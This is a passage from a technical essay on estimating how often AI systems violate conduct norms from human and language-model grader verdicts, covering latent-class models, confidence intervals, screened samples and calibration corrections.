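| 0 | 9,894.7 | 0.0002 | 2.4 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 45.8 |

About 10 of the 46 come from clear violations, 29 from contested transcripts and 7 from clean ones. All contested transcripts have the same *p* and differ only in which graders happened to read them, yet the model counts one with two flags as almost certainly a violation and one with no flags as almost certainly acceptable.

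Graders flag 95% of clear violations and 30% of contested transcripts. The model combines these rates into a single sensitivity of 63%, which doesn't describe any real group of transcripts.

For System B, the model with three graders estimates a violation rate of 0.30% and a grader sensitivity of 90%. The same pool graded both systems with the same care, but its apparent sensitivity is much lower on System A because more of System A's flagged transcripts are contested. An auditor who sees such a gap has reason to suspect that error rates depend on the transcripts as well as the graders.

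### Why a perfect fit is weak evidence

The two-class model reproduces System A's verdicts exactly. With three interchangeable graders, the data are the numbers of transcripts with one, two and three flags, and the model has three unknowns to fit them. Two classes are enough to match the first three moments of *p*, whatever its real distribution. Recording which grader gave each verdict would not help test the model, because there would then be seven unknowns and seven numbers to match.

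With five interchangeable graders, the data give five numbers but the model still has only three unknowns, so it can fail to fit. The table shows the best two-class fit to System A.

| Flags from five graders | Actual transcripts per 10,000 | Best two-class fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 21.7 |
| 2 | 31.0 | 23.7 |
| 1 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| 0 | 9,857.5 | 9,857.4 |

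Transcripts flagged by all five graders are over four times as common as the model predicts. A standard test of fit would usually detect this discrepancy in an audit of 10,000 transcripts. An auditor with only 1,000 transcripts would probably miss the discrepancy, because on average fewer than one of them would have five flags.

The estimate also changes with the number of graders. With five, the two-class model gives System A a violation rate of 0.72%, up from 0.46%, and a sensitivity of 48%. If there really were two classes, adding graders would make the estimate more precise but would not systematically raise it.

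The auditor could then try three classes. This model has five unknowns, and with unlimited transcripts it would recover System A's composition exactly: 0.1% of transcripts with a flag probability of 0.95, 1.0% with 0.30, and 98.9% with 0.001. But the auditor would still have to decide whether the middle class consists of violations, because the model would not show this. The violation rate would be 1.1% if the auditor counts that class and 0.1% if not.

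In practice, extra graders are less informative than in this example. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, studied models that allow medical test results to depend on each other even among patients with the same disease status. If the analyst chooses the wrong form of dependence, estimates of prevalence and accuracy can be biased. With few tests, standard checks may not distinguish the right form from the wrong one.

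A missing class can be equally hard to detect. If patients fall into more than two hidden classes, a two-class model can pass the usual checks of fit and still give badly biased estimates of prevalence and test accuracy. This matters, for example, when evaluating rapid tests in Tanzania for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection.

### Tests against a known answer

Pepe and Janes had data on 666 people who took three tests for hearing impairment. They also had a more reliable measurement for everyone, so they could compare the model's estimates with the truth. The model estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, but it was actually 42%.

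The model's probabilities for individuals were also much too extreme. For people who tested positive on all three tests, it estimated a 99% chance of being impaired, but only 63% of them were. For those who tested negative on all three, it estimated a chance of under 1%, but 23% of them were impaired. The tests tended to be wrong about the same people. The model could not account for this, so agreement between the tests made them look more accurate than they were. It estimated that the first test gave false positives for 13% of unimpaired people, but the true figure was 40%.

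This condition was common, and the error would matter more for a rare one. In *Latent Class Analysis* (2021), Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues simulated studies of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Each simulated person took five imperfect tests. The researchers varied the number of people (250 or 1,000), the prevalence (8% or 40%) and the process that generated the test results.

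The results were worst when the prevalence was 8%, the study had 250 people, and some people were more likely than others of the same disease status to test positive. Under these conditions, one simulated study gave an estimated prevalence of 12.3% and another gave 37.5%. The model used for these estimates had the correct form, because it allowed for this variation, but the data contained too little information. Different models often gave similar but wrong estimates, so agreement between models offers little reassurance.

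A prevalence of 8% is still about sixteen times System A's expected-grader rate. An audit can include many more transcripts than these studies had patients, which reduces chance variation but does not correct errors caused by a wrong model.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, are more optimistic about models that allow dependence between tests. They simulated 500 people taking five tests. When tests were related and the model assumed independence, the estimates of accuracy were biased and their uncertainty intervals too often missed the true values. Allowing for dependence reduced precision only slightly, even when the tests were independent, so they recommend it by default. But half of their simulated people had the disease, which gives a model far more information about sensitivity than an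 audit with ten clear violations in 10,000 transcripts.

Independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* used a latent-class model to evaluate laboratory tests for a genetic variant, and found no convincing evidence that errors were related across methods. A person's genotype is a definite fact, and a mistake with one method gives little reason to expect a mistake with another.

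Independence is much harder to defend when the graders are language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tried several ways of combining their verdicts. On MNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, the Dawid-Skene method was less accurate than a simple majority vote, although it helped on another benchmark. The paper attributes this to the method's tendency to misjudge error rates when the graders' mistakes are highly correlated. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that language models share training data and methods, so their errors could be related in almost any way. Without the independence assumption, their verdicts determine only a range of possible values for the prevalence.

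### Adding the difficulty of each case

The Dawid-Skene model treats all violations as equally easy to recognise. Han and colleagues relax this by giving each item its own characteristics, borrowing from the theory of educational tests. In their model, the chance that a grader gives the correct verdict is

λ + (1 − λ) × 1/(1 + e^(−δ(α − β))).

Here α is the grader's accuracy, with separate values for violations and non-violations, and β is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, δ, controls how sharply the item separates accurate graders from less accurate ones, and λ is the chance of guessing correctly. If every item has β = 0, δ = 1 and λ = 0, the model reduces to the Dawid-Skene model.

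One of their datasets shows why difficulty might matter. Five dentists examined thousands of X-rays for caries, an early stage of tooth decay. They agreed surprisingly little, especially on X-rays that at least one dentist considered positive, and some found caries far more often than others. Han and colleagues check a model against such data by generating artificial ratings from the model and comparing the pattern of votes with the real one.

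A model that includes difficulty can describe a contested transcript better, but it still assigns the transcript one true class. Suppose we know that a transcript's *p* is 0.30. The verdicts would be the same whether it was a difficult violation that 70% of graders miss or a difficult non-violation that 30% flag by mistake.

The model therefore has to rely on its other assumptions. Suppose that, on an item of average difficulty, graders flag a violation 95% of the time and a non-violation 0.1% of the time, as they do with the clear and clean transcripts in the example. Without guessing and with δ set to 1, a contested transcript that 70% of graders accept must have a difficulty of 3.8 if it is a violation and 6.1 if it is not. Han and colleagues assume that difficulties follow a standard bell curve centred on zero, which makes 3.8 about 70,000 times as likely as 6.1. Even if only one transcript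 in a thousand is a violation, the model would classify this one as a violation, despite most graders accepting it. A different assumption about difficulty could reverse the result.

Most models that include item difficulty still assume that votes are independent after accounting for the item and the grader, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes. They can allow for a transcript that every grader finds hard, but not for a misunderstanding that only two of the graders share.

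Transcripts may also not fall into separate classes. *AGORA* (2026), which studies how to combine ratings from language models, notes that the Dawid-Skene model is wrong if the hidden quality is continuous. Pressure on a customer probably varies by degree, from a friendly reminder to harassment. A two-class model would divide that range at a point that nobody chose and that depends on the graders and the mix of transcripts.

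### Checking part of the sample

A more reliable remedy is for the auditor to find the true class of some cases by checking them against a gold standard, a measurement that can be treated as correct, and then fit the model to the checked and unchecked cases together. Koukounari and colleagues, who credit the idea to a paper by Albert and Dodd, tested it in simulations with 20% or 50% of people checked.

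Checking even 20% of cases against a gold standard greatly improved the estimates. With no checks, the average error in a test's estimated sensitivity was as large as 40 percentage points in the worst setting. With 20% checked, it was at most about 10 points in the small studies and potentially negligible in the larger ones. Using the wrong model caused much less error than having no gold standard.

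A random check is inefficient when violations are rare. A random fifth of 10,000 transcripts from System A would contain about two clear violations and 20 contested transcripts. The auditor would do better to check all 105 transcripts that at least one of three graders flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because about 34 contested transcripts receive no flags. If the checker counts contested transcripts as violations, the flagged group contains only about 76 of the 110 violations.

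For schistosomiasis, the gold standard would be a test for the parasite's DNA. An auditor has a similar check when a violation depends on a fact, such as whether the assistant quoted the wrong price. For a contested transcript, the only available check may be a senior person's ruling. Fitting the model to these rulings gives an estimate of how often that person would find a violation. That rate is clearly defined, but a violation here means whatever that person rules to be one.

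### Careless graders and strict readers

The model works well when each transcript has a checkable true class and graders make independent mistakes. Suppose a norm forbids quoting a price that differs from the price list, and 1% of transcripts break it. Three graders read every transcript. Two are careful, and each catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant transcripts. The third is careless, and catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant transcripts.

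Averaging their verdicts gives a rate of 1.56%, mostly because of the careless grader's false flags. A majority vote gives 0.96%. With enough transcripts, the latent-class model gives the correct rate of 1.00% and also identifies the careless grader. If only a careful grader flags a transcript, the model gives it a 16% chance of being a violation. If only the careless grader flags it, the chance is below 0.1%. The model works only if the auditor records who gave each verdict and collects enough verdicts from each grader to estimate their error rates.

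The same calculation can treat a different reading of the norm as carelessness. Suppose three equally careful graders read every transcript from System A. Strict graders learned the sales norm as "do not press customers" and flag contested transcripts as often as clear violations. Lenient graders learned it as "do not lie to close a sale" and flag contested transcripts as rarely as clean ones.

| Graders | Estimated violation rate | Apparent error of the grader in the minority |
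|---|---|---|
| One strict, two lenient | 0.10% | False-flag rate of 1.05%, against 0.1% for the others |
| Two strict, one lenient | 1.10% | Sensitivity of 9%, against 95% for the others |

The model fits the verdicts perfectly in both cases. Replacing one lenient grader with a strict one raises the violation rate elevenfold, and whoever is in the minority appears to grade inaccurately. A majority vote would give similar rates, 0.10% and 1.00%, but it would not produce an error table that seems to prove the minority wrong. An auditor who used that table to retrain or dismiss graders would remove one reading of the norm from the pool, and later audits would show less disagreement.

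Pepe and Janes point out that in medicine, latent-class analysis can estimate how accurately a test detects a disease that nobody has defined, which leaves it unclear what the accuracy refers to. The published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that analysts must justify their assumptions about how tests are related, partly by giving "a clear clinical definition of disease". The price norm meets this requirement because the price list determines which transcripts are violations. The sales norm does not, because the strict and lenient graders disagree about its definition.

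## How wide should the confidence interval be?

The rates given so far for System A are exact values for its whole output. An auditor has only a sample of transcripts, graded by a few of the people who could have graded them, so a confidence interval may have to allow for chance in which transcripts and which graders were selected.

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 transcripts at random from System A and has each one graded three times, drawing a new grader for each grade. These 30,000 grades give one confidence interval for the majority rate and another for the expected-grader rate.

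### Two intervals from the same grades

For the majority rate, each transcript counts as 0 or 1. If the rate is *R*, the variance of one result is *R*(1 − *R*), and the standard error of the average over *n* transcripts is √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*). With *R* = 0.32% and *n* = 10,000, the standard error is 0.056 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 0.21% to 0.43%.

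For the expected-grader rate, each transcript contributes its soft label, which varies for two reasons. Transcripts differ in their flag probability *p*, and this adds Var(*p*). The graders who happen to read a transcript also matter. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) includes a short proof that the average of *k* randomly drawn annotators' labels has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*k* for a given item. Averaging this over all transcripts and adding the two parts gives

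variance of the estimate = [Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*k*] / *n*.

For System A, Var(*p*) is 0.00178 and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is 0.00314. With three grades per transcript, the bracket is 0.00282, the standard error is 0.053 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 0.39% to 0.60%. The auditor can estimate this standard error without knowing *p* by dividing the standard deviation of the 10,000 soft labels by √10,000.

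These formulas work poorly when only a few transcripts are flagged. In a sample of 1,000 transcripts with three majority flags, the first formula gives a lower limit below zero. An exact binomial calculation gives an interval of about 0.06% to 0.9%.

### Why 30,000 grades are not 30,000 observations

The three grades on a transcript tend to agree. Once one grader has flagged it, a flag from the next grader is much more likely and so less informative. Treating all 30,000 grades as independent observations would therefore make the interval for the expected-grader rate too narrow, at ±0.08 points instead of ±0.10.

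The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance in grades that comes from differences between transcripts:

ρ = Var(*p*) / (E[*p*](1 − E[*p*])) = 0.00178 / 0.00491 = 0.36.

This is the same quantity as the kappa calculated earlier for two graders from one pool. Dividing the correct variance by the one that assumes independence gives the design effect:

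design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ = 1 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.72.

The 30,000 grades therefore carry about as much information as 17,400 independent ones, so the confidence interval must be √1.72 ≈ 1.31 times as wide as it would be if the grades were independent.

The correlation can be much higher when the grades all come from one source. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had each of seven language models judge the same answers ten times. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, even among answers with the same true label. Ten ratings therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

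### Graders as a second sample

So far, we have assumed that every grade comes from a new grader. In practice, a few people usually do all the grading, and some are stricter than others. Chew and colleagues distinguish an annotator's passing lapses from their stable tendencies. Lapses largely average out over thousands of transcripts, but a grader's strictness does not, because it affects every transcript they grade.

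Suppose five graders share the 30,000 grades equally, and personal rates across the qualified pool have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A personal rate is the share of all System A's transcripts that one grader would flag. The average personal rate of five randomly chosen graders has a variance of 0.2²/5, which has to be added to the variance from sampling transcripts:

0.053² + 0.2²/5 = 0.0028 + 0.0080 = 0.0108.

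The standard error is now 0.104 percentage points, and the interval widens to about 0.29% to 0.70%. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the choice of graders. Adding graders would therefore narrow the interval, even if the total number of grades stayed the same, while grading more transcripts with the same graders would hardly narrow it.

| Graders sharing the work | Interval with 10,000 transcripts | Interval with unlimited transcripts |
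|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29% to 0.70% | 0.32% to 0.67% |
| 20 | 0.36% to 0.63% | 0.41% to 0.58% |
| 100 | 0.38% to 0.61% | 0.45% to 0.53% |

These figures assume that the auditor knows the standard deviation is 0.2 points. Estimating it from the same five graders adds uncertainty, and a standard correction for this widens the first interval to roughly 0.25% to 0.74%.

Even the corrected interval can miss the expected-grader rate when the pool contains distinct factions. Suppose 30% of graders flag every contested transcript and 70% flag none. All five graders have a 17% chance of coming from the larger group. The auditor would then estimate a rate of about 0.19%, with an interval of roughly 0.12% to 0.26%, although the expected-grader rate is 0.49%. Because the five graders would have nearly identical personal rates, the auditor could not detect the problem from the data.

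Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how ignoring shared graders affects comparisons between AI models. They repeatedly redrew items and raters from existing datasets and tested whether they could detect that one simulated model was worse than another. In one dataset, the same people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. With this dataset, 500 ratings were enough for a significant result on most measures when the simulation ignored the batches, but five of the eight measures needed 2,500 when it accounted for them. These are significance tests rather than violation rates, but an auditor who ignores shared graders also overcounts independent observations.

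The width of the interval depends on whether the graders are a sample from a wider pool. A company might define its norm through a standing committee of five, so that the violation rate is the average rate at which those five people object. If the auditor assigns transcripts to them at random, the interval of 0.39% to 0.60% is appropriate, because there is no wider pool to generalise to. That interval does not estimate what a sixth person would flag. If the auditor wants to claim that qualified people in general object to 0.49% of transcripts, or that another team would get a similar result, the five are a sample and the wider interval applies.

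In one intermediate case, the five graders are drawn from a pool of only 20. The auditor has observed a quarter of the pool, so the grader variance falls by a quarter and the interval is about 0.31% to 0.68%.

### When nobody flags anything

If a sample contains no flags, the usual formulas give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. The rule of three gives a more sensible 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent transcripts. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 10,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.03%.

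Suppose three graders read each of *n* transcripts and none of them flags anything. The rule of three then puts an upper limit of 3/*n* on the share of transcripts that at least one of three graders would flag. The same limit applies to the majority rate, because a majority can't flag a transcript that nobody flags. It also applies to the expected-grader rate, because the chance that one grader flags a transcript is never higher than the chance that at least one of three does.

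Here *n* has to be the number of transcripts, not the number of grades. If graders always agreed, the second and third grades on each transcript would add no information, so 30,000 grades would support the same limit as 10,000.

The auditor also has to check whether the zero is a count of individual flags or majority flags. If individual graders flagged some transcripts but no majority did, the rule of three gives an upper limit only for the majority rate. Suppose three graders review each transcript independently, and each has a 0.5% chance of flagging it. A sample of 10,000 transcripts would have a 47% chance of containing no majority flags, in which case the rule would give a limit of 0.03%. The expected-grader rate would still be 0.5%, about 17 times that limit.

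A small audit with no flags is weak evidence. With 200 transcripts, the upper limit is 1.5%, and System A would have a 37% chance of getting no flags if each transcript were graded once. But a large audit that grades each transcript once will almost always have some flags, because graders would mistakenly flag about ten of every 10,000 transcripts even if a system had no violations.

### Screened samples

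When violations are rare, auditors often use a program to pick out suspicious transcripts and have people read mainly those. The estimate remains unbiased if every transcript has a known, non-zero chance of selection and is weighted by the inverse of that chance. However, the interval can become very sensitive to a few grades.

Suppose a screening program sorts a million transcripts from System A and flags 10,000 as suspicious. The auditor has graders read all 10,000 and a random 2,000 of the other 990,000. Each of those 2,000 represents 495 transcripts, so wrongly grading one of them as a violation adds about 0.05 percentage points to the estimated violation rate. If each transcript is graded once, about two such errors are likely. With none, the estimate will be about 0.10 points lower than usual, and with four it will be about 0.10 points higher.

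To see whether screening is worthwhile, suppose the program selects all 1,000 clear violations and 9,000 of the 10,000 contested transcripts. The table compares three ways of choosing 12,000 transcripts to grade.

| Transcripts graded | Expected-grader rate, one grade each | Majority rate, three grades each |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 at random | ±0.13 points | ±0.10 points |
| 10,000 selected, 2,000 passed over | ±0.16 points | ±0.07 points |
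| 1,400 selected, 10,600 passed over | ±0.07 points | ±0.04 points |

For the expected-grader rate, the second design is worse than no screening, even though the program is very accurate. Slips on clean transcripts make up a fifth of that rate, and the design measures them from only 2,000 transcripts. The majority rate is affected less because a vote removes nearly all slips.

The estimate of the majority rate can also look more precise than it is. In nearly two thirds of such audits, no panel would flag any of the 2,000 transcripts sampled from the 990,000. The ordinary formula would then give the 990,000 a contribution of zero with no uncertainty, while the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.15 percentage points.

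The third design samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, an old principle of survey sampling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related rule that estimates during the audit where human labels vary most.

Dobi and colleagues found a similar limit to screening in simulations of their system at Pinterest. Choosing content partly by its risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample heavily on high-risk content, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. In production, they look for days when a few heavily weighted items dominate the estimate, and experts review the most influential positives before the team accepts a sudden rise as real.

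Weights cannot correct for changes in how people grade. In the cell-image experiments, Epping and colleagues found that people raised more false alarms as cancerous cells became more common. A screened batch contains far more violations than ordinary traffic, so graders may flag transcripts more readily. If they mistakenly flagged 0.2% of clean transcripts instead of 0.1%, the estimate would increase by about 0.10 percentage points, and the interval would not reveal the change.

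### More transcripts or more graders each?

With a fixed total of *G* grades, using *k* per transcript leaves *G*/*k* transcripts. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

variance = [*k* Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]] / *G*.

This is smallest when *k* is 1. As long as new transcripts are free, grading a new one always narrows the interval for the expected-grader rate more than grading an old one again. The table shows the options for 30,000 grades.

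| Grades per transcript | Transcripts | Expected-grader rate | Majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.49% ± 0.08 | 0.49% ± 0.08 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.49% ± 0.10 | 0.32% ± 0.11 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.49% ± 0.12 | 0.26% ± 0.13 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 0.49% ± 0.20 | 0.15% ± 0.17 |

New transcripts can cost money to produce, especially if each one records a long task by an AI agent. If a transcript costs as much as *c* grades, the best number of grades per transcript is √(*c* E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / Var(*p*)). For System A, this is about three when *c* = 5.

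For the majority rate, the auditor can't choose *k* freely, because changing the panel size changes the estimand. They can still use fewer grades per transcript by calling in a third grader only when the first two disagree. In System A, 30,000 grades would then cover almost 15,000 transcripts instead of 10,000, and the interval would narrow from ±0.11 to ±0.09 points.

Estimating the threshold share requires several grades on some transcripts, since single grades give almost no information about how *p* varies. But giving every transcript 20 grades would waste most of them on clean ones. The auditor could instead collect three grades on each of 10,000 transcripts and then 20 fresh grades on the roughly 105 with at least one flag. This adds only about 2,100 grades. Counting the transcripts that more than half of the fresh graders flag gives about 0.11% on average, close to the true threshold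 share of 0.10%. A transcript with *p* just above one half would get no flags in the first stage about one time in eight, so this method could miss some transcripts in other populations.

Recent studies of whether to label more items or collect more labels per item have different aims, so their results can look contradictory. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two classifiers when the budget is large enough. They assume that each label is more likely right than wrong and that unlabelled items are cheap. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also favours spreading labels across more items, but for predicting how panels of annotators would label a collection of items. In all 15 comparisons, spreading the budget did better than concentrating it on fewer items, and significantly so in 14.

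By contrast, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing two models reliably with the fewest total ratings almost always required more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. Several of the measures in *Forest vs Tree* score a model on how closely it matches the full distribution of human answers to each item, which a single rating cannot show.

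Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that more items generally help when the aim is to match a majority vote, and more raters help when the aim is to capture the range of opinion. An expected-grader rate is an average over transcripts and does not require an accurate picture of opinion on any one of them, so the advice to use ten raters does not apply.

An auditor who doesn't know the variances in advance can estimate them in a pilot. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes this approach, called generalizability theory. In a first study, the auditor estimates how much of the variance comes from items, raters and other sources. In a second, the auditor uses those estimates to choose how many of each to include.

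It is riskier to keep grading until the interval looks narrow enough. Gao and colleagues note that ordinary intervals generally lose their coverage guarantee when the results determine when to stop. When violations are rare, a sample that happens to contain few flags has a small estimated standard error, so grading tends to stop on samples that make the system look safe. Gao and colleagues' method produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

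### What the interval leaves out

A latent-class model also produces an interval, but the calculation assumes the model is correct. For System A, with three grades on each of 10,000 transcripts, the estimate is 0.46%, and the usual large-sample method gives an interval of about 0.23% to 0.69%. With a million transcripts, this narrows to 0.44% to 0.48%. Both intervals exclude the 0.72% that the same model gives with five graders and the 0.1% or 1.1% that a three-class model gives, because they reflect only how much the estimate would vary between samples with the same model and number of graders.

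Zhang and Martinez fitted a two-class model to 42 combinations of language model, instructions and dataset, then checked its confidence intervals against human labels. The model assumed independent ratings, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true prevalence in only 62% of cases on one dataset and 52% on the other. Adding a single parameter for correlated ratings raised coverage to about 90% on both. In their simulations, however, even the improved model's intervals contained the true prevalence only 44% of the time when the correlation was 0.90.

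Assumptions about graders' accuracy can have a similar effect. McDonald and Hodgson (2018), in *Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence*, simulated three tests for tuberculosis in 875 badgers, 24% of which were infected. With accurate prior assumptions about the tests, the model's 95% interval was 19.4% to 30.8%. They then assumed that one test almost never gave a false positive, although it actually gave one for 6.4% of uninfected animals. The interval became 24.7% to 33.8%, which is narrower and excludes the true 24%.

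The wording and layout of the grading task also add variation. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of 3,000 tweets, collected with five versions of the same labelling task. The share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across the versions, and the total variance was 13 to 15 times what sampling alone would produce. Offensive tweets were common in this collection, so the effect may differ in size for a rare violation. An audit that uses only one version of the task cannot measure this variation.

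Reiter and colleagues could add the variation between versions to their error calculation because all the versions were meant to measure the same thing. An auditor cannot do this with the majority rate and the expected-grader rate, because their true values differ (0.32% and 0.49%). An interval widened to cover both would not estimate either one better, and the auditor could not find out which to call the violation rate by adding more transcripts or graders.

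## Which rate does a model grader estimate?

A model grader can grade every transcript in an audit at little cost, but it makes mistakes and may interpret the norm differently from people. Auditors therefore have people grade some of the same transcripts and use the comparison to correct the model's rate. The corrected rate estimates whichever rate the human labels define, such as the majority rate or the expected-grader rate.

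Suppose a model grader flags 90% of clear violations, 50% of contested transcripts and 0.3% of clean ones. Of every 10,000 transcripts from System A, it would flag 9 clear violations, 50 contested transcripts and 30 clean ones, for a total of 0.89%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model graders. The formula uses the same symbols as the latent-class model, but the human reference replaces the hidden true class. Here π is the share of transcripts labeled as violations in the human reference, φ is the share of those violations that the model grader flags (its sensitivity), and ψ is the share of the other transcripts that it flags (its false-flag rate).

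The model's flags come from both groups, so the total share it flags, *m*, is

*m* = πφ + (1 − π)ψ.

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

π = (*m* − ψ) / (φ − ψ).

The auditor measures *m* on all the transcripts, and estimates φ and ψ from the ones that both people and the model have graded.

If a violation means a transcript with *p* above one half, only the clear violations count, and the model's sensitivity is 90%. All its flags on contested transcripts then count as false, which raises the false-flag rate to 0.80%. The corrected rate is (0.00887 − 0.00798) / (0.900 − 0.00798), or 0.10%.

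If the reference is a majority vote of three graders, the panel flags about 22 of the 100 contested transcripts in every 10,000 and accepts the other 78. The model flags half of each group, so 11 of its flags count as correct and 39 as false.

| Reference label | Model's sensitivity | Model's false-flag rate | Corrected rate, System A |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* above one half | 90% | 0.80% | 0.10% |
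| Majority of three | 63% | 0.69% | 0.32% |
| One random grader | 48% | 0.65% | 0.49% |

The sensitivities and false-flag rates rest on the assumption that, among transcripts of the same kind, the model's verdicts are unrelated to people's. The corrected rates would be the same without it.

The model behaves identically in every row. When the reference is a panel's vote, the model's sensitivity is how often it also flags a transcript that the panel flagged. Its sensitivity against a single grader is only 48%, but a second human grader would confirm even fewer of the first one's flags, 37%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, likewise note that error rates estimated from imperfect human labels measure agreement with the annotator rather than correctness.

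Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth. They assume that people agree, or that a fixed procedure has already resolved any disagreements. They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response, and took each user's vote as the true label. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of responses.

The correction, calibrated on a tenth of the pairs, reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. This "true" win rate is close to an expected-grader rate, because it measures how often a user who happened to vote preferred the model. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when annotators systematically disagree, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements.

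### Carrying a calibration to another system

Human grades are expensive, so an auditor may want to calibrate a model grader on one system and reuse the result on the next. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid if the grader flags the same share of violations in both systems and the same share of non-violations in both, even if one system has many more violations. They confirmed this in a simulation where the calibration and test sets had different shares of correct answers.

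Systems A and B do not meet this condition, even though the model treats each kind of transcript the same way in both. The model flags 0.62% of System B's transcripts. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity and false-flag rate measured on System A gives impossible results.

| Reference label | System B, corrected with A's calibration | System B, true value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* above one half | −0.19% | 0.25% |
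| Majority of three | −0.11% | 0.29% |
| One random grader | −0.06% | 0.40% |

Contested transcripts are five times as common in System A as in System B. Under the first definition, the model's flags on these transcripts add 0.50 percentage points to its false-flag rate in System A but 0.10 points in System B. The calibration from System A therefore predicts that the model will flag 0.80% of non-violations in System B, which is higher than its total flag rate there.

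Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for this error. With π as System B's true rate, it is

[π(φ_B − φ_A) + (1 − π)(ψ_B − ψ_A)] / (φ_A − ψ_A).

Under the first definition, the two sensitivities are equal and the false-flag rates differ by 0.40 points, so the estimate is about 0.44 points too low. An auditor who gets a negative rate can at least tell that something is wrong. Applying System B's calibration to System A gives 0.54% instead of 0.10%, which looks plausible but is more than five times the correct rate.

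Fiedler also found this kind of failure in real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Larger models then judged their reasoning without seeing the final answer letter. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen according to the benchmark's answer key, which Fiedler treated as the truth.

When Fiedler calibrated the judges on Qwen's answers and applied the correction to both models, Gemma appeared to be 33.0 points worse with one judge and 21.8 points worse with the other. Both confidence intervals lay entirely below zero. The first judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Calibrating separately on each model removed this confident but wrong result, but widened the intervals to about 100 points.

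Some of the judges' apparent errors may come from a mismatch between their instructions and the answer key. Fiedler asked them to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, but the key records only whether the final letter was right. A judge that correctly rejected bad reasoning behind a lucky guess would be marked wrong.

Fiedler recommends checking φ − ψ, known as Youden's *J*, for each system before sharing a calibration. A low value means the judge barely distinguishes the two classes, and a large difference between systems suggests that the calibration will not transfer. In the mathematics questions, the differences in *J* were not clearly distinguishable from zero, but the shared calibration still gave a misleading comparison.

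For a rare violation, this check can fail even with unlimited data. Under the first definition, *J* is high and almost equal for the two systems, at 0.892 for System A and 0.896 for System B. Yet the shared calibration makes System B's rate look 0.29 points lower than System A's when it is 0.15 points higher. A difference of 0.4 points in the false-flag rate matters little when accuracy is around 70%, but it is larger than either system's violation rate. The auditor should therefore compare that difference with the violation rate.

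Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups of responses, such as short and long ones. That would work here if the auditor could tell in advance which transcripts are contested. Otherwise, it is safest to have people grade a new random sample from each system.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the model's average directly. People grade a random subsample of the transcripts, and the auditor calculates

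estimate = average model verdict on all transcripts + average of (human verdict − model verdict) on the subsample.

Write *M* for the model's verdict and *X* for the human one, with 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. On average, the estimate equals

E[*M*] + E[*X* − *M*] = E[*X*].

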